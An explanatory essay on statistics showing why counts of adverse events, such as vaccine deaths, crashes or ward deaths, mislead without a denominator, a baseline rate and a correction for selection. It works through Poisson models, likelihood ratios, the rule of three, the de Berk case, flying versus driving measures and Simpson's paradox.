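# Why a Count of Adverse Events Does Not Show Risk Without a Denominator and a Baseline

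## What does a bare count of adverse events leave out?

An adverse event is a harm that follows the use of something, such as a medicine or a vehicle, whether or not that thing caused it. Regulators, hospitals and newspapers publish totals of these events, such as the number of deaths after a vaccination or crashes in a new kind of car. Each total is a count of the events that somebody observed or reported, not divided by anything. In epidemiology, the study of how often illness and injury occur and why, counting is only the first step. CDC's *Lesson 1*, the opening chapter of a textbook from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, describes counting the cases, dividing them by an appropriate denominator to get a rate, and then comparing the rates of different periods or groups. News reports often give only the count, which readers can easily mistake for a measure of the danger.

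### True stories about a large group

Scott Alexander's 2015 Slate Star Codex essay *Cardiologists and Chinese Robbers* shows how persuasive a count can be on its own. It lists dozens of news stories about misconduct by cardiologists. One in Maryland performed over 500 dangerous and unnecessary operations for money, and eleven in Kentucky also performed unnecessary operations for money. Others harassed their staff, and one on Long Island hired a hitman to kill a rival. Together, the stories make the profession look corrupt. Alexander then admits that he chose cardiologists more or less at random and knows of no evidence that they behave worse than anyone else. The list gives readers no sense that the United States has tens of thousands of cardiologists.

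Alexander takes the general argument from Alyssa Vance, who named it the "Chinese robber fallacy", which means pinning on one group a problem that other groups have just as badly. China has over a billion people. If one in a thousand of them is a robber, a hostile writer has a million true stories to tell, even if robbers are more common everywhere else. Alexander estimates that telling them all, at one every ten seconds for twelve hours a day, would take four months. The correct figure is nearly eight, which strengthens his point. The supply of examples grows with the size of the group as well as with its rate of wrongdoing, so a long list drawn from a huge group is weak evidence that the group is unusually bad. Asking for more examples, the natural remedy for a generalisation from one, therefore does little to help. A long list is not evidence of innocence either, since a profession with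 a real problem would also produce one.

The Slate Star Codex essay uses police brutality to show why a count of incidents needs the number of officers beside it. Suppose a reader hears one horrible story a week and guesses that fifty more go unreported for each, for a total of about 2,650 incidents a year. If the country has 100,000 police officers, and each incident involves a different one, about one officer in 38 is brutal in a given year. With 500,000 officers it is one in 189, and with ten million about one in 3,800. Alexander does not give the true number of officers and tells his readers to look it up. He complains that people form a firm view of the problem without knowing that number to within a factor of ten.

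Checking each story does not solve this problem, because confirming every robbery verifies the count without supplying the size of the population. Alexander later argued in Astral Codex Ten's *Sorry, I Still Think I Am Right About The Media* that news outlets of every kind seldom invent facts and mislead mainly by reporting true ones without context.

MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024) describes a study in *Science* by Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand that offers some evidence for this worry. They showed thousands of survey participants the headlines of 130 stories about vaccines and measured how each headline changed people's intention to get a COVID-19 vaccine. They used the results to predict the effect of 13,206 links widely viewed on Facebook in the first three months of the vaccine rollout, and combined each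 prediction with the number of people who had viewed the link. Stories that Facebook's fact-checkers had flagged as false drew 0.3% of the 2.7 billion views. Unflagged vaccine-sceptical stories lowered the intention to vaccinate by an estimated 2.3% per user, compared with 0.05% for flagged stories, a 46-fold difference, according to Your Local Epidemiologist's *How should we address stories of death after vaccination?*, a newsletter article on the study.

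The most viewed link was a *Chicago Tribune* story whose headline, as given by MIT Sloan, began "A Healthy Doctor Died Two Weeks After Getting a COVID Vaccine". It had 54.9 million views, more than six times as many as all the flagged stories combined. The death was real, but the headline left out how many people had been vaccinated by then without dying and how many doctors die in any two-week period. The 46-fold figure needs some care because it rests on predicted changes in people's stated intentions, not on vaccination records. The gap comes from reach, since a flagged falsehood did more harm per view than a true story.

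### Total harm, personal risk, cause and trend

In an invented example, a newspaper reports that forty people died after taking a new sleeping tablet. What other information a reader needs depends on what they want to learn from this count.

A hospital planner may need only the total, and a count is the right kind of number for that. CDC gives the example of estimating how many isolation units or vaccine doses an area may need. But a bare count leaves out the reporting fraction, which is the share of events that reach the database or the news. If the forty reported deaths are only half of the total, eighty people died. The total also depends on how a case is defined. CDC defines a suspected case of rubella as any widespread rash that comes on suddenly, which also covers rashes from measles, chickenpox and drug allergies.

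A patient who has been prescribed a tablet wants to know how likely she is to die if she takes it. To work out that risk, she needs the denominator, which is the number of people, doses, miles or other units in which the event could have happened. Risk is the probability that one person suffers the event in a stated period. If 20,000 people took the tablet for a year and 40 died, the risk was 2 per 1,000 over the year. If two million people took it and 40 died, the risk was 2 per 100,000.

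A risk cannot be interpreted without a stated period. The epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman (2002), in *Measuring Disease Occurrence and Causal Effects*, imagines a newspaper report that women of 60 have a 2% risk of dying from cardiovascular disease. That figure is far too high for the next week, high even for the next year, and well below the risk over the rest of their lives.

Time also affects exposure, the amount of contact with the suspected cause. Suppose the 20,000 patients each took the tablet for only three months, and all forty deaths occurred in those months. Epidemiologists measure exposure in person-time, the number of people multiplied by the time each was under observation, which here is 5,000 person-years. Dividing events by person-time gives a rate, in this case 8 deaths per 1,000 person-years. If the same patients had each taken the tablet for a full year, again with forty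 deaths, the rate would have been 2 per 1,000 person-years, a quarter as high.

In *Example*, a teaching page on news reports of disease, Jeff Martin asks for three quantities: events, persons and time. The sentence "There were 84 traffic fatalities during the holidays" gives only the number of events. A reader can guess that the holidays were a three-day weekend and that the persons were the residents of a particular place, but the guess may be wrong.

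Real studies need person-time because people drop out. *Measures of Risk*, a later lesson in the CDC textbook, describes a study of 2,100 women whom investigators followed for up to four years. Sixteen developed heart disease, and the investigators lost touch with 1,384. Dividing 16 by 2,100 gives 7.6 cases per 1,000 women over four years, or 1.9 per 1,000 a year, but this assumes that every woman they lost touch with stayed healthy. Dividing by the 6,400 person-years of actual observation gives 2.5 per 1,000 person-years. This method treats ten people followed for one year as equal to one person followed for ten, which is false where risk rises with age.

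Without a denominator, a comparison of counts can make the group at lower risk look like the one at higher risk. In another study from the same lesson, 511 women without diabetes and 72 women with diabetes died during follow-up. But the women without diabetes contributed 36,653 person-years, while those with diabetes contributed 1,862. The death rate was 13.9 per 1,000 person-years among women without diabetes and 38.6 among women with it.

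A rate can still mislead if its denominator is mislabeled. To show why rates matter, a CDC textbook reports that Delaware had 13.8 births per 1,000 women aged 15 to 44 in 2003. The state had 11,264 births that year, so the rate implies about 816,000 women in that age group, which was roughly Delaware's entire population.

A regulator deciding whether to withdraw the tablet needs to know whether it caused the deaths. People who sleep badly die of heart attacks and cancer whether or not they take a tablet. Rothman calls it an elementary principle that someone can be exposed to a suspected cause and then fall ill without any connection between the two. Similarly, a vaccine may be working even though some vaccinated people catch the disease, if unvaccinated people catch it more often. The regulator therefore needs the baseline rate (also called the background rate or base rate), which is how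 often the event happens without the suspected cause. Ideally, this rate would come from the same patients over the same year without the tablet. Nobody can observe that, so the regulator has to use a group of people who did not take it.

The expected number of deaths is the baseline rate multiplied by the total exposure time. The absolute risk difference is the risk with the exposure minus the risk without it, and the relative risk is the ratio of those two risks. Rothman compares these measures to two ways of judging an investment: $1,000 that grows to $1,150 gains more money than $100 that grows to $120, but less in proportion. For forty deaths among 20,000 people who each took the tablet for a year, the expected number and both risk measures depend on the baseline.

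| Baseline, deaths per 1,000 people a year | Expected deaths | Observed deaths | Absolute risk difference over the year | Relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 40 | 1 more per 1,000 | 2 |
| 2 | 40 | 40 | none | 1 |
| 4 | 80 | 40 | 2 fewer per 1,000 | 0.5 |

Even when we know how many patients took a tablet, forty deaths among them could be consistent with the tablet doubling the risk of dying, halving it, or leaving it unchanged. Comparing their death rate with a baseline can distinguish these possibilities only if the people in the baseline group resemble the patients in everything except taking the tablet.

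Showing whether a risk is rising also requires an earlier count, collected in the same way and with its own denominator. If 20 of 5,000 users died last year and 40 of 20,000 died this year, deaths have doubled while the risk has halved, from 4 per 1,000 to 2. Martin found a mild example of confusing counts with rates in a 2003 Associated Press story. Its headline announced a fall in chickenpox rates, but the story gave only counts for four US states: about 102,200 cases in 1990 and 24,500 in 2001. The headline was probably right, because the four states would have had to lose three-quarters of their people for the rate to stay the same. A change in population could more easily explain a smaller change in cases.

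The public had less excuse for misjudging the danger to police in 2015. In a poll that the Slate Star Codex essay cites, 58% of likely US voters agreed that there was a "war on police". The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, pointed out at the time that 2015 was on course to be the second safest year for police since 1887, measured by the number of officers deliberately shot dead. The killings in the news were real, but the coverage left out the figures for earlier years.

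A low count can mislead in the same way. Alexander recalls in Astral Codex Ten that in early 2020 several newspapers correctly reported that influenza had killed far more people than the new coronavirus. But the coronavirus had not yet spread far in the United States, so its death toll was a poor guide to how dangerous an infection was or how many more people the virus would kill.

### Two strengths of the claim

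A count of adverse events does not by itself give a risk, because a risk is a fraction and the count is only its numerator. The stronger claim that a count without context is meaningless is harder to defend. LibreTexts' *Measures of Disease Frequency* describes an outbreak of meningococcal meningitis among six students at Oregon State University in 2017–18, where health officials normally expected no cases and needed only the number six to act. Choosing between the two claims requires evidence about how common such examples are and how much they rely on unstated knowledge of denominators and baselines.

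## What can be inferred from a count alone?

On average, the number of deaths among a medicine's users that reach a regulator's database equals the rate at which users die multiplied by the exposure and the reporting fraction.

average number of reports = death rate × exposure × reporting fraction

Suppose the users of the sleeping tablet are young and healthy, with a baseline death rate of 10 per 100,000 person-years. If a million of them each take it for a year, about 100 will die even if the tablet is harmless. If 40% of these deaths reach the database, the regulator will receive about 40 reports. The same calculation applies to crashes of a new car or harms linked to an AI system.

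The actual number of reports will differ from the average by chance, and the Poisson distribution describes by how much. It applies when a great many people each have a small chance of an event, and one person's event has no influence on another's. If the average is μ, the probability of exactly k events is

P(k) = e^(−μ) × μ^k ÷ k!

where e is about 2.718 and k! means k × (k − 1) × … × 1. With an average of 4, the probability of exactly four reports is about 20%, and the probability of nine or more is about 2%. The standard deviation, a measure of the typical distance from the average, is the square root of μ. For an average of 40 it is about 6, and roughly 95% of the time the count will fall between 28 and 53.

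Real reports fit this pattern only roughly. One coach crash can kill thirty people, and one news story can prompt dozens of readers to send in reports. Counts then vary more than the formula implies, so a high count is less surprising. *Healthcare serial killer or coincidence?* (Green, Gill and colleagues, 2022), a Royal Statistical Society report on suspected murders by medical staff, applies such a model to heart attacks but excludes contagious infections because one case can cause others.

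### One count, three unknowns

A regulator who has only the count can estimate the product of the three numbers behind it, but not the individual numbers. Each row of this table gives the same average count.

| Users, each for one year | Deaths per 100,000 person-years | Share of deaths reported | Average number of reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 10 | 40% | 40 |
| 2,000,000 | 10 | 20% | 40 |
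| 500,000 | 20 | 40% | 40 |
| 100,000 | 100 | 40% | 40 |

With a baseline of 10, the tablet is harmless in the first two rows, doubles the death rate in the third and multiplies it by ten in the fourth. Collecting more years of reports would give a more precise estimate of the product but would not separate its parts. Brennan, Bannick and colleagues (2021) point out in *Analysis and Methods to Mitigate Effects of Under-reporting in Count Data* that an analyst can always assume complete reporting and fit the counts as well as a model that allows for under-reporting. Only extra assumptions or outside information can rule out complete reporting.

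A rising count has the same ambiguity. *A Bayesian Model of Underreporting for Sexual Assault on College Campuses* (Bradshaw and Blei, 2024) examines the assaults that students reported to 1,973 US colleges. The total grew by nearly 50% between 2014 and 2018, while the number of students stayed close to 10.6 million, so a larger student population cannot explain the increase. More assaults could explain it, but so could a greater willingness to report them, which would be good news.

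Bradshaw and Blei tried to separate the true number of events from the reporting rate by giving their model priors, which are probability distributions expressing what an analyst believes before seeing the data. They report an earlier finding by Moreno and Giron that some standard "uninformative" priors, which are meant to express ignorance, make the estimated true number of events infinite, because the counts cannot rule out a reporting rate close to zero. Bradshaw and Blei therefore drew on a national survey that also asks about crimes nobody reported to the police, and their results suggest that reporting rates rose.

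That conclusion depends a good deal on the priors, which let a college's reporting probability vary much more from year to year than its rate of assaults. The survey's estimate for people aged 18 to 20 rose from 3.2 assaults per 1,000 in 2015 to 10.1 in 2018. Estimates for such a narrow age group are noisy, but these do not rule out a real increase.

A count sometimes rises because people are checking more. Western Growers' *Why Counts Cannot be Used for Comparisons. Why the Denominator Matters* (2026), an article from a farm trade association, describes a hypothetical facility whose count of positive tests peaked in 2024. The share of tests that came back positive was falling, because the facility was testing far more. The association treats the lower share as an improvement, which follows only if the extra tests covered places as likely to be contaminated as those tested before.

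The reporting fraction cancels out of a comparison between two products only if it is the same for both. For example, two tablets might have equal numbers of users, with 60 reported deaths for the first and 30 for the second. If 60% of deaths are reported for the first and 20% for the second, the true totals are 100 and 150, so the tablet with fewer reports has the higher death rate. *Comparing the toxicity of two drugs in the framework of spontaneous reporting* (1996) warns that unequal reporting can exaggerate, cancel or reverse a difference between drugs, and proposes calculating how unequal it would have to be to overturn the result. In this example, the first tablet's reporting fraction would have to be more than twice the second's.

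Suspicion of a nurse can change the fraction of deaths that investigators class as suspicious. Green and colleagues describe a hypothetical ward with 1,000 patients a year, where deaths double from 100 to 200 because the patients are sicker or the staffing is worse. An innocent nurse starts work there just before the rise. Unbiased investigators would class 10% of deaths as suspicious in both years, so their count would double from 10 to 20. But if investigators suspect her and class 5% of deaths as suspicious before her arrival and 15% after it, the count rises sixfold, from 5 to 30.

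Doctors also cannot easily exclude coincidental deaths by reviewing each case. *GLP‐1 receptor agonists and serious adverse events*, a review of a family of diabetes and weight-loss drugs, describes a trial of one of them, albiglutide. Investigators who did not know which patients had received the drug judged that the treatment had caused five deaths, but three of those five patients had been taking a placebo.

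Apart from duplicates and mistaken diagnoses, there must be at least as many events as reports, so dividing the number of reports by the number of people exposed gives a minimum risk. Caster, Norén and Edwards (2014), in *Computing limits on medicine risks based on collections of individual case reports*, checked this with Pandemrix, a 2009 swine flu vaccine, and the sleep disorder narcolepsy. By mid-August 2010, Finland had one report among 688,566 vaccinated people aged 4 to 19, which gives a minimum of 1.5 per million. A later study found 46 cases in that group, or 67 per million. The minimum was correct but far too low to be reassuring. It also applies to all narcolepsy after vaccination, including any cases that would have occurred without the vaccine.

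### How strongly forty deaths count as evidence

The 40 reports become much more informative if the regulator learns the exposure, the reporting fraction and the baseline. With a million users, a harmless tablet would be expected to produce 40 reports, the same number the regulator received. With 100,000 users, it would be expected to produce 4, so 40 is ten times the expected number.

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly this evidence favours one explanation over another. It is the probability of the count under the first explanation divided by its probability under the second. To compare a relative risk of r with no effect, the regulator divides the Poisson formula with average rμ by the same formula with average μ. Most of it cancels, leaving

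likelihood ratio = r^k × e^(−(r−1)μ)

where k is the number of reports received and μ the number expected with no effect. For a doubling of risk, r is 2. Each report received then doubles the ratio, and each report expected divides it by about 2.7.

With 4 reports expected, 40 reports are about 20 billion times as probable if the tablet doubles the death rate as if it does nothing. With 40 expected, they are about 200,000 times as probable if the tablet does nothing as if it doubles the rate. The two probabilities are equal at about 28 expected reports, or roughly 690,000 users.

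The likelihood ratio compares only the two explanations chosen for it. If 4 reports were expected, a doubling of the death rate explains the count much better than no effect does, but a tenfold increase explains it far better than either. If 40 were expected, the count is strong evidence against a doubling but almost no evidence against a small increase. Compared with no effect, the ratio is 0.8 for a 10% increase and 0.5 for a 20% increase. A 20% increase would mean 20 extra deaths a year among a million users.

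Vaccine safety monitors in the United States use a version of this ratio on health records that arrive every week. Kulldorff and Silva (2017), in *Continuous Post-Market Sequential Safety Surveillance with Minimum Events to Signal*, describe a test that uses whichever increased risk fits the data best, namely k/μ. The natural logarithm of the ratio is then

(μ − k) + k × ln(k/μ)

Every new look at the data is another opportunity for a false alarm. To keep the chance of any false alarm at 5% over the whole period of surveillance, the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio usually has to reach 3 or 4, which corresponds to a ratio of about 20 to 55. Forty reports when 4 were expected give a logarithm of 56.

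Kulldorff and Silva also found that it is better not to raise an alarm at the first event. In one of their set-ups, requiring at least three events before an alarm increased the chance of detecting a true doubling from 92.1% to 93.6% and shortened the average time to detection. Ruling out alarms based on one or two events allows a lower threshold for alarms based on three or more.

For rare conditions, a few reports can be enough to make coincidence an unlikely explanation. Begaud (1994), in *False-Positives in Spontaneous Reporting*, calculated how many coincidental reports a regulator should expect from the background risk, the number of patients treated and the share of cases reported. In most practical situations, coincidence could account for only one to three reports. If a condition affects one person in a million each year, a drug has 200,000 users and 25% of cases are reported, the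 expected number of coincidental reports is 0.05, and the probability of three or more is about 1 in 50,000.

### When the expected number is uncertain

These calculations treat μ as exact, but it seldom is. The reporting fraction is often little better than a guess, and *Aspects to consider in causality assessment of safety signals* notes that exposure estimates are based mostly on sales data. Finding a suitable baseline is also difficult.

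The regulator might consider 100,000 users and a million users equally likely, and want to know whether the tablet multiplies the death rate by ten. A harmless tablet with a million users would lead to 40 reports on average, and so would a tablet with 100,000 users that multiplied the death rate by ten. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so the forty deaths provide no evidence either way.

Less extreme uncertainty about the expected number, μ, also greatly weakens the evidence. If μ is exactly 20, forty reports favour a doubling of risk over no effect by about 2,300 to one. If the regulator's best estimate of μ is instead 20 with a standard deviation of 10, the regulator must average the probability of forty reports under each explanation over all the plausible values of μ, including the high ones that make forty unremarkable. If those values follow a gamma distribution, a common choice for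 quantities that cannot be negative, the ratio falls to about 3.

Waiting for more deaths would barely help, because a larger count reduces the role of chance but does not correct an error in the baseline, the exposure or the reporting fraction. With 400 reports and an expected number of 200, give or take 100, the ratio is still only 3.3.

Schuemie, Bu and colleagues (2022), in *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance*, measured this kind of error in US health records from the 2009–10 swine flu vaccination campaign. They chose 93 outcomes that nobody believes the vaccine causes, such as a bruised toe. One of their methods compared the rate of each outcome in the 28 days after vaccination with a baseline rate from the previous season. If the baseline had been right, the ratios of the two rates would have differed from 1 only by chance, but they varied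 much more widely than that and tended to be too high.

Schuemie and colleagues then widened the margin of error to match that scatter. This changed the results more than correcting for repeated looks did, yet the usual Poisson test corrects only for repeated looks and treats the background rate as certain. *Exact conditional maximized sequential probability ratio test adjusted for covariates* (2019) develops a test for cases where the expected count is itself an estimate. Schuemie and colleagues' method also covers other biases, but it assumes that the error for the suspected outcome resembles the errors for bruised toes and the other outcomes they used. They admit that this is a leap of faith, though a smaller one than assuming no error at all.

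The expected number can also vary from person to person. In 2003 a Dutch court convicted Lucia de Berk, a children's nurse, of murdering patients, partly because so many deaths and resuscitations occurred on her shifts. A law psychologist whom the court consulted as a statistician put the probability of such a coincidence at one in 342 million. Gill, Groeneboom and de Jong (2010), in *Elementary Statistics on Trial (the case of Lucia de Berk)*, reworked his data, which covered 27 incidents in 1,734 shifts. De Berk worked 201 of those shifts, and 14 of the incidents occurred during them.

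The probability was so small partly because the psychologist had mistakenly multiplied the results for three wards, a method that makes a nurse look more suspicious simply for having worked in several places. Pooling the wards gives about one in 3.8 million, but this still assumes that every shift has the same chance of an incident, whoever is on duty. Nurses differ, for example, in how readily they call a doctor, and a doctor's visit can turn an event into an "incident". When Gill and colleagues let the rate vary between nurses, the probability rose to one in 49.

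This is more variation than the modest amount they describe, since it implies that in two out of three pairs of nurses, one has at least twice the other's incident rate. They also assumed this spread rather than measured it, so the figure of one in 49 is hardly more reliable than the one it replaces. It does show how much the original figure depended on assuming that all nurses have the same incident rate. A court acquitted de Berk at a retrial in 2010.

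### Clusters picked because they are large

People commit the Texas sharpshooter fallacy when they notice a cluster of deaths because it is large and then calculate its probability as if they had chosen that place and time in advance. The name comes from the story of a man who fires at the side of a barn, paints a target around the tightest group of holes and claims to be a good shot.

In July 2014, three passenger planes crashed within eight days. *Another tragic cluster but how surprised should we be* (2014), an article in the statistics magazine Significance, calculated how unusual this was. Over the previous ten years, 91 commercial flights carrying at least 18 passengers had crashed, an average of 0.2 in any eight days. The Poisson probability of three or more crashes in one particular eight-day period is about 1 in 1,000. But ten years contain 456 consecutive eight-day periods, and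 the chance that at least one of them has three or more crashes is 41%. Allowing the eight days to start at any time raises the chance to 59%, so a cluster that looked like a sign of growing danger was more likely than not to occur at some point in a decade.

Green and colleagues give a similar example. If 1,000 events fall at random over a year, the chance that a particular day has eight or more is below 1%, but the chance that at least one day does is above 93%.

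The simplest correction is to multiply the probability of the cluster by the number of clusters that might have drawn attention. For the three reports of a rare condition above, a probability of 1 in 50,000 is impressive if the regulator had one drug and one condition in mind, but a regulator scanning 50,000 such combinations should expect about one of them to reach three reports by coincidence.

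It is often unclear how many candidates to count when correcting for selection. The psychologist in the de Berk case multiplied his result for the first ward by 27, the number of nurses who had worked there. He could as reasonably have counted every nurse in the country, since a similar cluster in any hospital might have led to a similar trial. He made no correction for the other two wards because de Berk was already a suspect. Fresh data can fairly test a suspicion that arose elsewhere, but the data from these wards were not independent of the suspicion. According to Gill and colleagues, the investigators discarded incidents outside de Berk's shifts and relied heavily on the memories of people who knew what they were looking for.

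Bayes' rule removes the need to count candidates by starting from the odds of the accusation before the evidence. Multiplying those odds by the likelihood ratio gives the odds after the evidence. Green and colleagues put the prior odds that any particular health worker is a serial killer at around one in millions, so chance may still be the better explanation for a cluster that is a million times more probable under murder than under chance. The likelihood ratio also leaves out causes that nobody has considered. On one English ward for newborns, an apparent rise in deaths raised suspicions of foul play until a statistician worked out when it began and a doctor recognised the date as the day the ward changed its supplier of milk formula.

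A cluster can still be a good reason to investigate. Colleagues of Harold Shipman, an English family doctor, raised concerns because an unusual number of his patients were dying. The first police inquiry found too little evidence to charge him. A later one found altered wills and falsified medical records, and in 2000 a court convicted him of 15 murders. Green and colleagues cite work by David Spiegelhalter and others suggesting that routine monitoring of death rates could have raised the alarm years earlier.

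### When nothing has happened yet

A count of zero can mislead too. Surgeons were reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths or complications when Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) wrote *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*. They reminded readers of a formula that Hanley and Lippman-Hand had published in 1983, now known as the "rule of three". If an event has not occurred in n patients, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its risk is about 3/n.

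The rule follows from the Poisson formula. When the average number of events is μ, the probability of no events is e^(−μ), which falls to 5% when μ is 3. If the risk were above 3/n, the average number of events in n patients would be above 3, and the chance of seeing none would be below 5%. A surgeon with no deaths in 100 operations can therefore rule out a risk of death much above 3%, but 3% would still be high for many operations. The approximation works well when n is above 30.

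The upper limit from the rule of three is a poor substitute for an estimate of risk. Suppose one treatment has killed none of 50 patients and another has killed one of 50. If an analyst uses the rule of three for the first and simple division for the second, the risks come out as 6% and 2%, and the treatment with fewer deaths looks worse. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns against mixing methods in this way, and adds that the rule's tendency to overstate risk compounds when analysts combine several risks.

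Suppose a procedure has ten steps, and each has gone 100 trials without a failure. The 95% upper limit for the total risk is about 3%, the same as for each step alone. Adding the ten steps' limits would give about 30%, but if the total risk were that high, the chance of seeing no failures in all 1,000 trials would be less than one in ten trillion.

*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends being candid rather than conservative, which means using everything already known about the risk and keeping the full range of uncertainty in later calculations. But a new operation or medicine may have little history to draw on, and people who disagree about its safety will also disagree about the prior.

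The rule of three also assumes that somebody would have recorded every event. With spontaneous reports, the limit has to be divided by the reporting fraction, which is the share of cases that people report. If 10,000 people have taken a drug and there are no reports, the rule seems to limit the risk to 3 in 10,000. But if people report only 5% of cases, the limit is 60 in 10,000. If the reporting fraction is unknown, the absence of reports sets no upper limit on the risk.

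## Which denominator and comparison group should be used?

Exposure to most activities can be measured in several ways, and the choice of denominator or comparison group can change or even reverse a comparison of risks.

### Flying and driving

In May 2026, Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University published a study of US airline safety that found one death for every 90.9 billion passenger-miles (one passenger carried one mile). Cars and other light vehicles had 6.9 deaths per billion miles, according to AviationPros' article on the study, *How safe is air travel really*. The death rate per mile was therefore about 630 times as high in light vehicles as on airlines.

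The study also found one death for every 97 million boardings, according to Avgeekery's *Embry-Riddle Aviation Safety Study Puts Viral Flying Fears Into Perspective*. At 6.9 deaths per billion miles, a ten-mile drive carries a risk of about 1 in 14 million, roughly seven times the risk of a flight. The hourly comparison depends on speed. If cars average 40 miles an hour and airliners 400, an hour in a car is about 60 times as dangerous as an hour in the air.

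| Measure | Risk by car divided by risk by air | A decision it serves |
|---|---|---|
| Per resident per year | 5,800 | Where a health department should try to prevent deaths |
| Per passenger-mile | 630 | Whether to move long-distance travel from road to air |
| Per hour | 60 | How to compare time spent travelling with time spent at work |
| Per journey (a ten-mile drive and one flight) | 7 | Whether a nervous passenger should worry about the next flight |

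The annual ratio is so large partly because Americans spend far more time in cars than in planes. Even climbing Mount Everest would look safer than driving on that measure, because so few people do it. But by the study's estimate, the climb is a million times more dangerous than boarding an airliner.

Flying is also safer than driving in official figures, but by a smaller margin. USAFacts' *Is flying safer than driving?* gives US Department of Transportation figures for 2023: 0.53 deaths per 100 million passenger-miles in cars and trucks, and 20 deaths in 773 billion miles of air travel. The death rate per mile was therefore about 200 times as high by road. The gap is smaller partly because the department, unlike Embry-Riddle, includes small on-demand air taxis, which accounted for 72% of air deaths between 2003 and 2023.

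The US road safety agency, NHTSA, reports 39,254 traffic deaths in 2024, or 1.19 per 100 million vehicle-miles. This is more than twice the rate per passenger-mile for car and truck passengers, because it includes pedestrians and motorcyclists, and because a car carrying four people for a mile adds four passenger-miles but only one vehicle-mile. The NHTSA rate suits a government measuring the harm from traffic, but it overstates the risk to someone in a car.

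Flying is safer on all of these American measures, but not when British car journeys are compared with flights worldwide. Road Safety GB's *Data shows slight fall in road deaths in 2024* (2025) puts deaths among car occupants in Great Britain at 692. People in England made an average of 922 trips each that year. If everyone in Great Britain travelled as often and made 60% of their trips by car, there was about one death per 50 million car journeys. Worldwide, airlines had one death per 13.7 million boardings between 2018 and 2022, according to MIT News, so a flight was about four times as dangerous as a British car journey. But if the average flight covered 1,000 miles, flying was about 20 times safer per mile than travelling on British roads.

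Someone choosing between driving and flying to the same place needs to know how each risk grows with distance. In *Measure for measure*, the statistician Arnold Barnett (2007) argues that the risk of dying on a flight hardly depends on its length. Of the 15 scheduled US domestic jet flights that ended in fatal accidents between 1987 and 2006, only one was at cruising altitude when the emergency began. Flying from Montreal to Vancouver with stops in Toronto and Calgary is therefore about three times as risky as flying nonstop. A rate per mile would make the two trips look about equally safe, because they cover almost the same distance.

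On highways, by contrast, the risk is spread almost evenly along the trip, as the science journalist Sid Perkins reports from a study by Michael Sivak and colleagues. By Embry-Riddle's figures, a 300-mile drive is about 200 times as dangerous as a nonstop flight, which carries about the same risk as driving a mile and a half. The average driver may be the wrong comparison, because the average includes drunk drivers and bad roads. But even a driver ten times safer than average would face about 20 times the risk of the flight over 300 miles. Comparing self-driving cars' crash rates per mile with the average driver's raises the same problem.

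The choice of numerator matters too. Barnett objects to counting fatal accidents because a crash that kills one passenger out of 300 then counts the same as one that kills all 300. Counting all accidents is worse. Between the early 1970s and the mid-1980s, accidents on US domestic jets more than doubled, while those that killed more than half the passengers fell by a factor of eight.

In 2007 Barnett preferred to measure risk as the probability that a passenger who picks a flight at random will die on it, which weights each crash by the share of its passengers killed. Barnett (2015) points out that passengers do not pick flights at random, because more of them travel on large planes. If large and small planes differ in safety, this measure gives a biased estimate of the risk to a random passenger. He suggests going back to dividing passengers killed by passengers carried.

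The choice of measure also affects whether flying seems to be getting safer. *Commercial Aviation Grew Safer Despite Higher Fatalities in 2025* (Goytia, 2026) reports figures from the International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency. Fatal accidents fell from 10 in 2024 to 4 in 2025, but deaths rose from 65 to 78 per billion passengers. The airlines' trade group, IATA (2026), instead counted a rise in fatal accidents, from seven to eight. Its measure of fatality risk rose from 0.06 to 0.17 per million flights, and two crashes accounted for over 77% of the deaths on board. With so few accidents, none of these changes is good evidence of a trend.

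Embry-Riddle's lead author, Mihhail Berezovski, argues that using several measures shows that the conclusion that flying is safe does not depend on one method. Barnett is wary of offering readers a "smorgasbord" of statistics because some rest on contradictory assumptions. For example, risk cannot both grow in proportion to the length of a flight and be independent of it. Berezovski's approach can show that a ranking holds across different measures, but a passenger choosing between one flight and three still has to decide which assumption is true.

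### Why most patients may be vaccinated

In an invented town of 10,000 people, 9,500 have had a vaccine and 500 have not. The risk of hospital admission is 10% for the unvaccinated and 1% for the vaccinated. The hospital admits 50 unvaccinated patients and 95 vaccinated ones, so 66% of its 145 patients are vaccinated, even though the vaccine cuts the risk by 90%.

A reader who takes this as evidence against the vaccine has confused two probabilities: the probability that a patient is vaccinated, which is 66%, and the probability that a vaccinated person becomes a patient, which is 1%. If v is the share of people who are vaccinated and r is their risk relative to the unvaccinated, then

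vaccinated share of patients = (v × r) ÷ (v × r + 1 − v)

If r is 0.1, the vaccinated share of patients is 9% when 50% of the town is vaccinated, 29% when 80% is, and 91% when 99% is. At 100% coverage, every patient is vaccinated, however effective the vaccine is.

Rearranging the formula gives an estimate of the relative risk from the patients and the coverage:

r = (vaccinated patients ÷ unvaccinated patients) × (1 − v) ÷ v

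The Hill's *COVID-19 vaccines work* (2021) reports that 257 vaccinated and 208 unvaccinated Israelis over 60 had severe COVID-19 on 25 August 2021, when about 90% of the age group was fully vaccinated. The formula gives a relative risk of 0.14, which is a reduction of 86%. This result is sensitive to the coverage figure because, when nearly everyone is vaccinated, a small error in coverage causes a large percentage error in the number of unvaccinated people. If the true coverage were 85%, the reduction would be 78%, and if it were 95%, the reduction would be 93%.

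### Age and Simpson's paradox

A comparison that uses correct denominators can still mislead if the two groups differ in something else that affects the risk. Epidemiologists call such a factor a confounder. Age is a confounder for COVID-19 vaccines because older people are more likely to be vaccinated and more likely to become seriously ill.

In a second invented town, half of the 10,000 residents are old and half are young. The vaccine cuts the risk by 90% in both age groups, but nearly all the old people have had it, compared with only half of the young people.

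| Group | Vaccinated people admitted to hospital | Unvaccinated people admitted to hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 98 of 4,900 (2%) | 20 of 100 (20%) |
| Young | 1 of 2,500 (0.04%) | 10 of 2,500 (0.4%) |
| Everyone | 99 of 7,400 (1.3%) | 30 of 2,600 (1.2%) |

Overall, vaccinated people are slightly more likely to go to hospital, because most of them are old and almost all the unvaccinated are young. This is Simpson's paradox, in which a relationship that holds within every group can shrink, disappear or reverse in the combined data.

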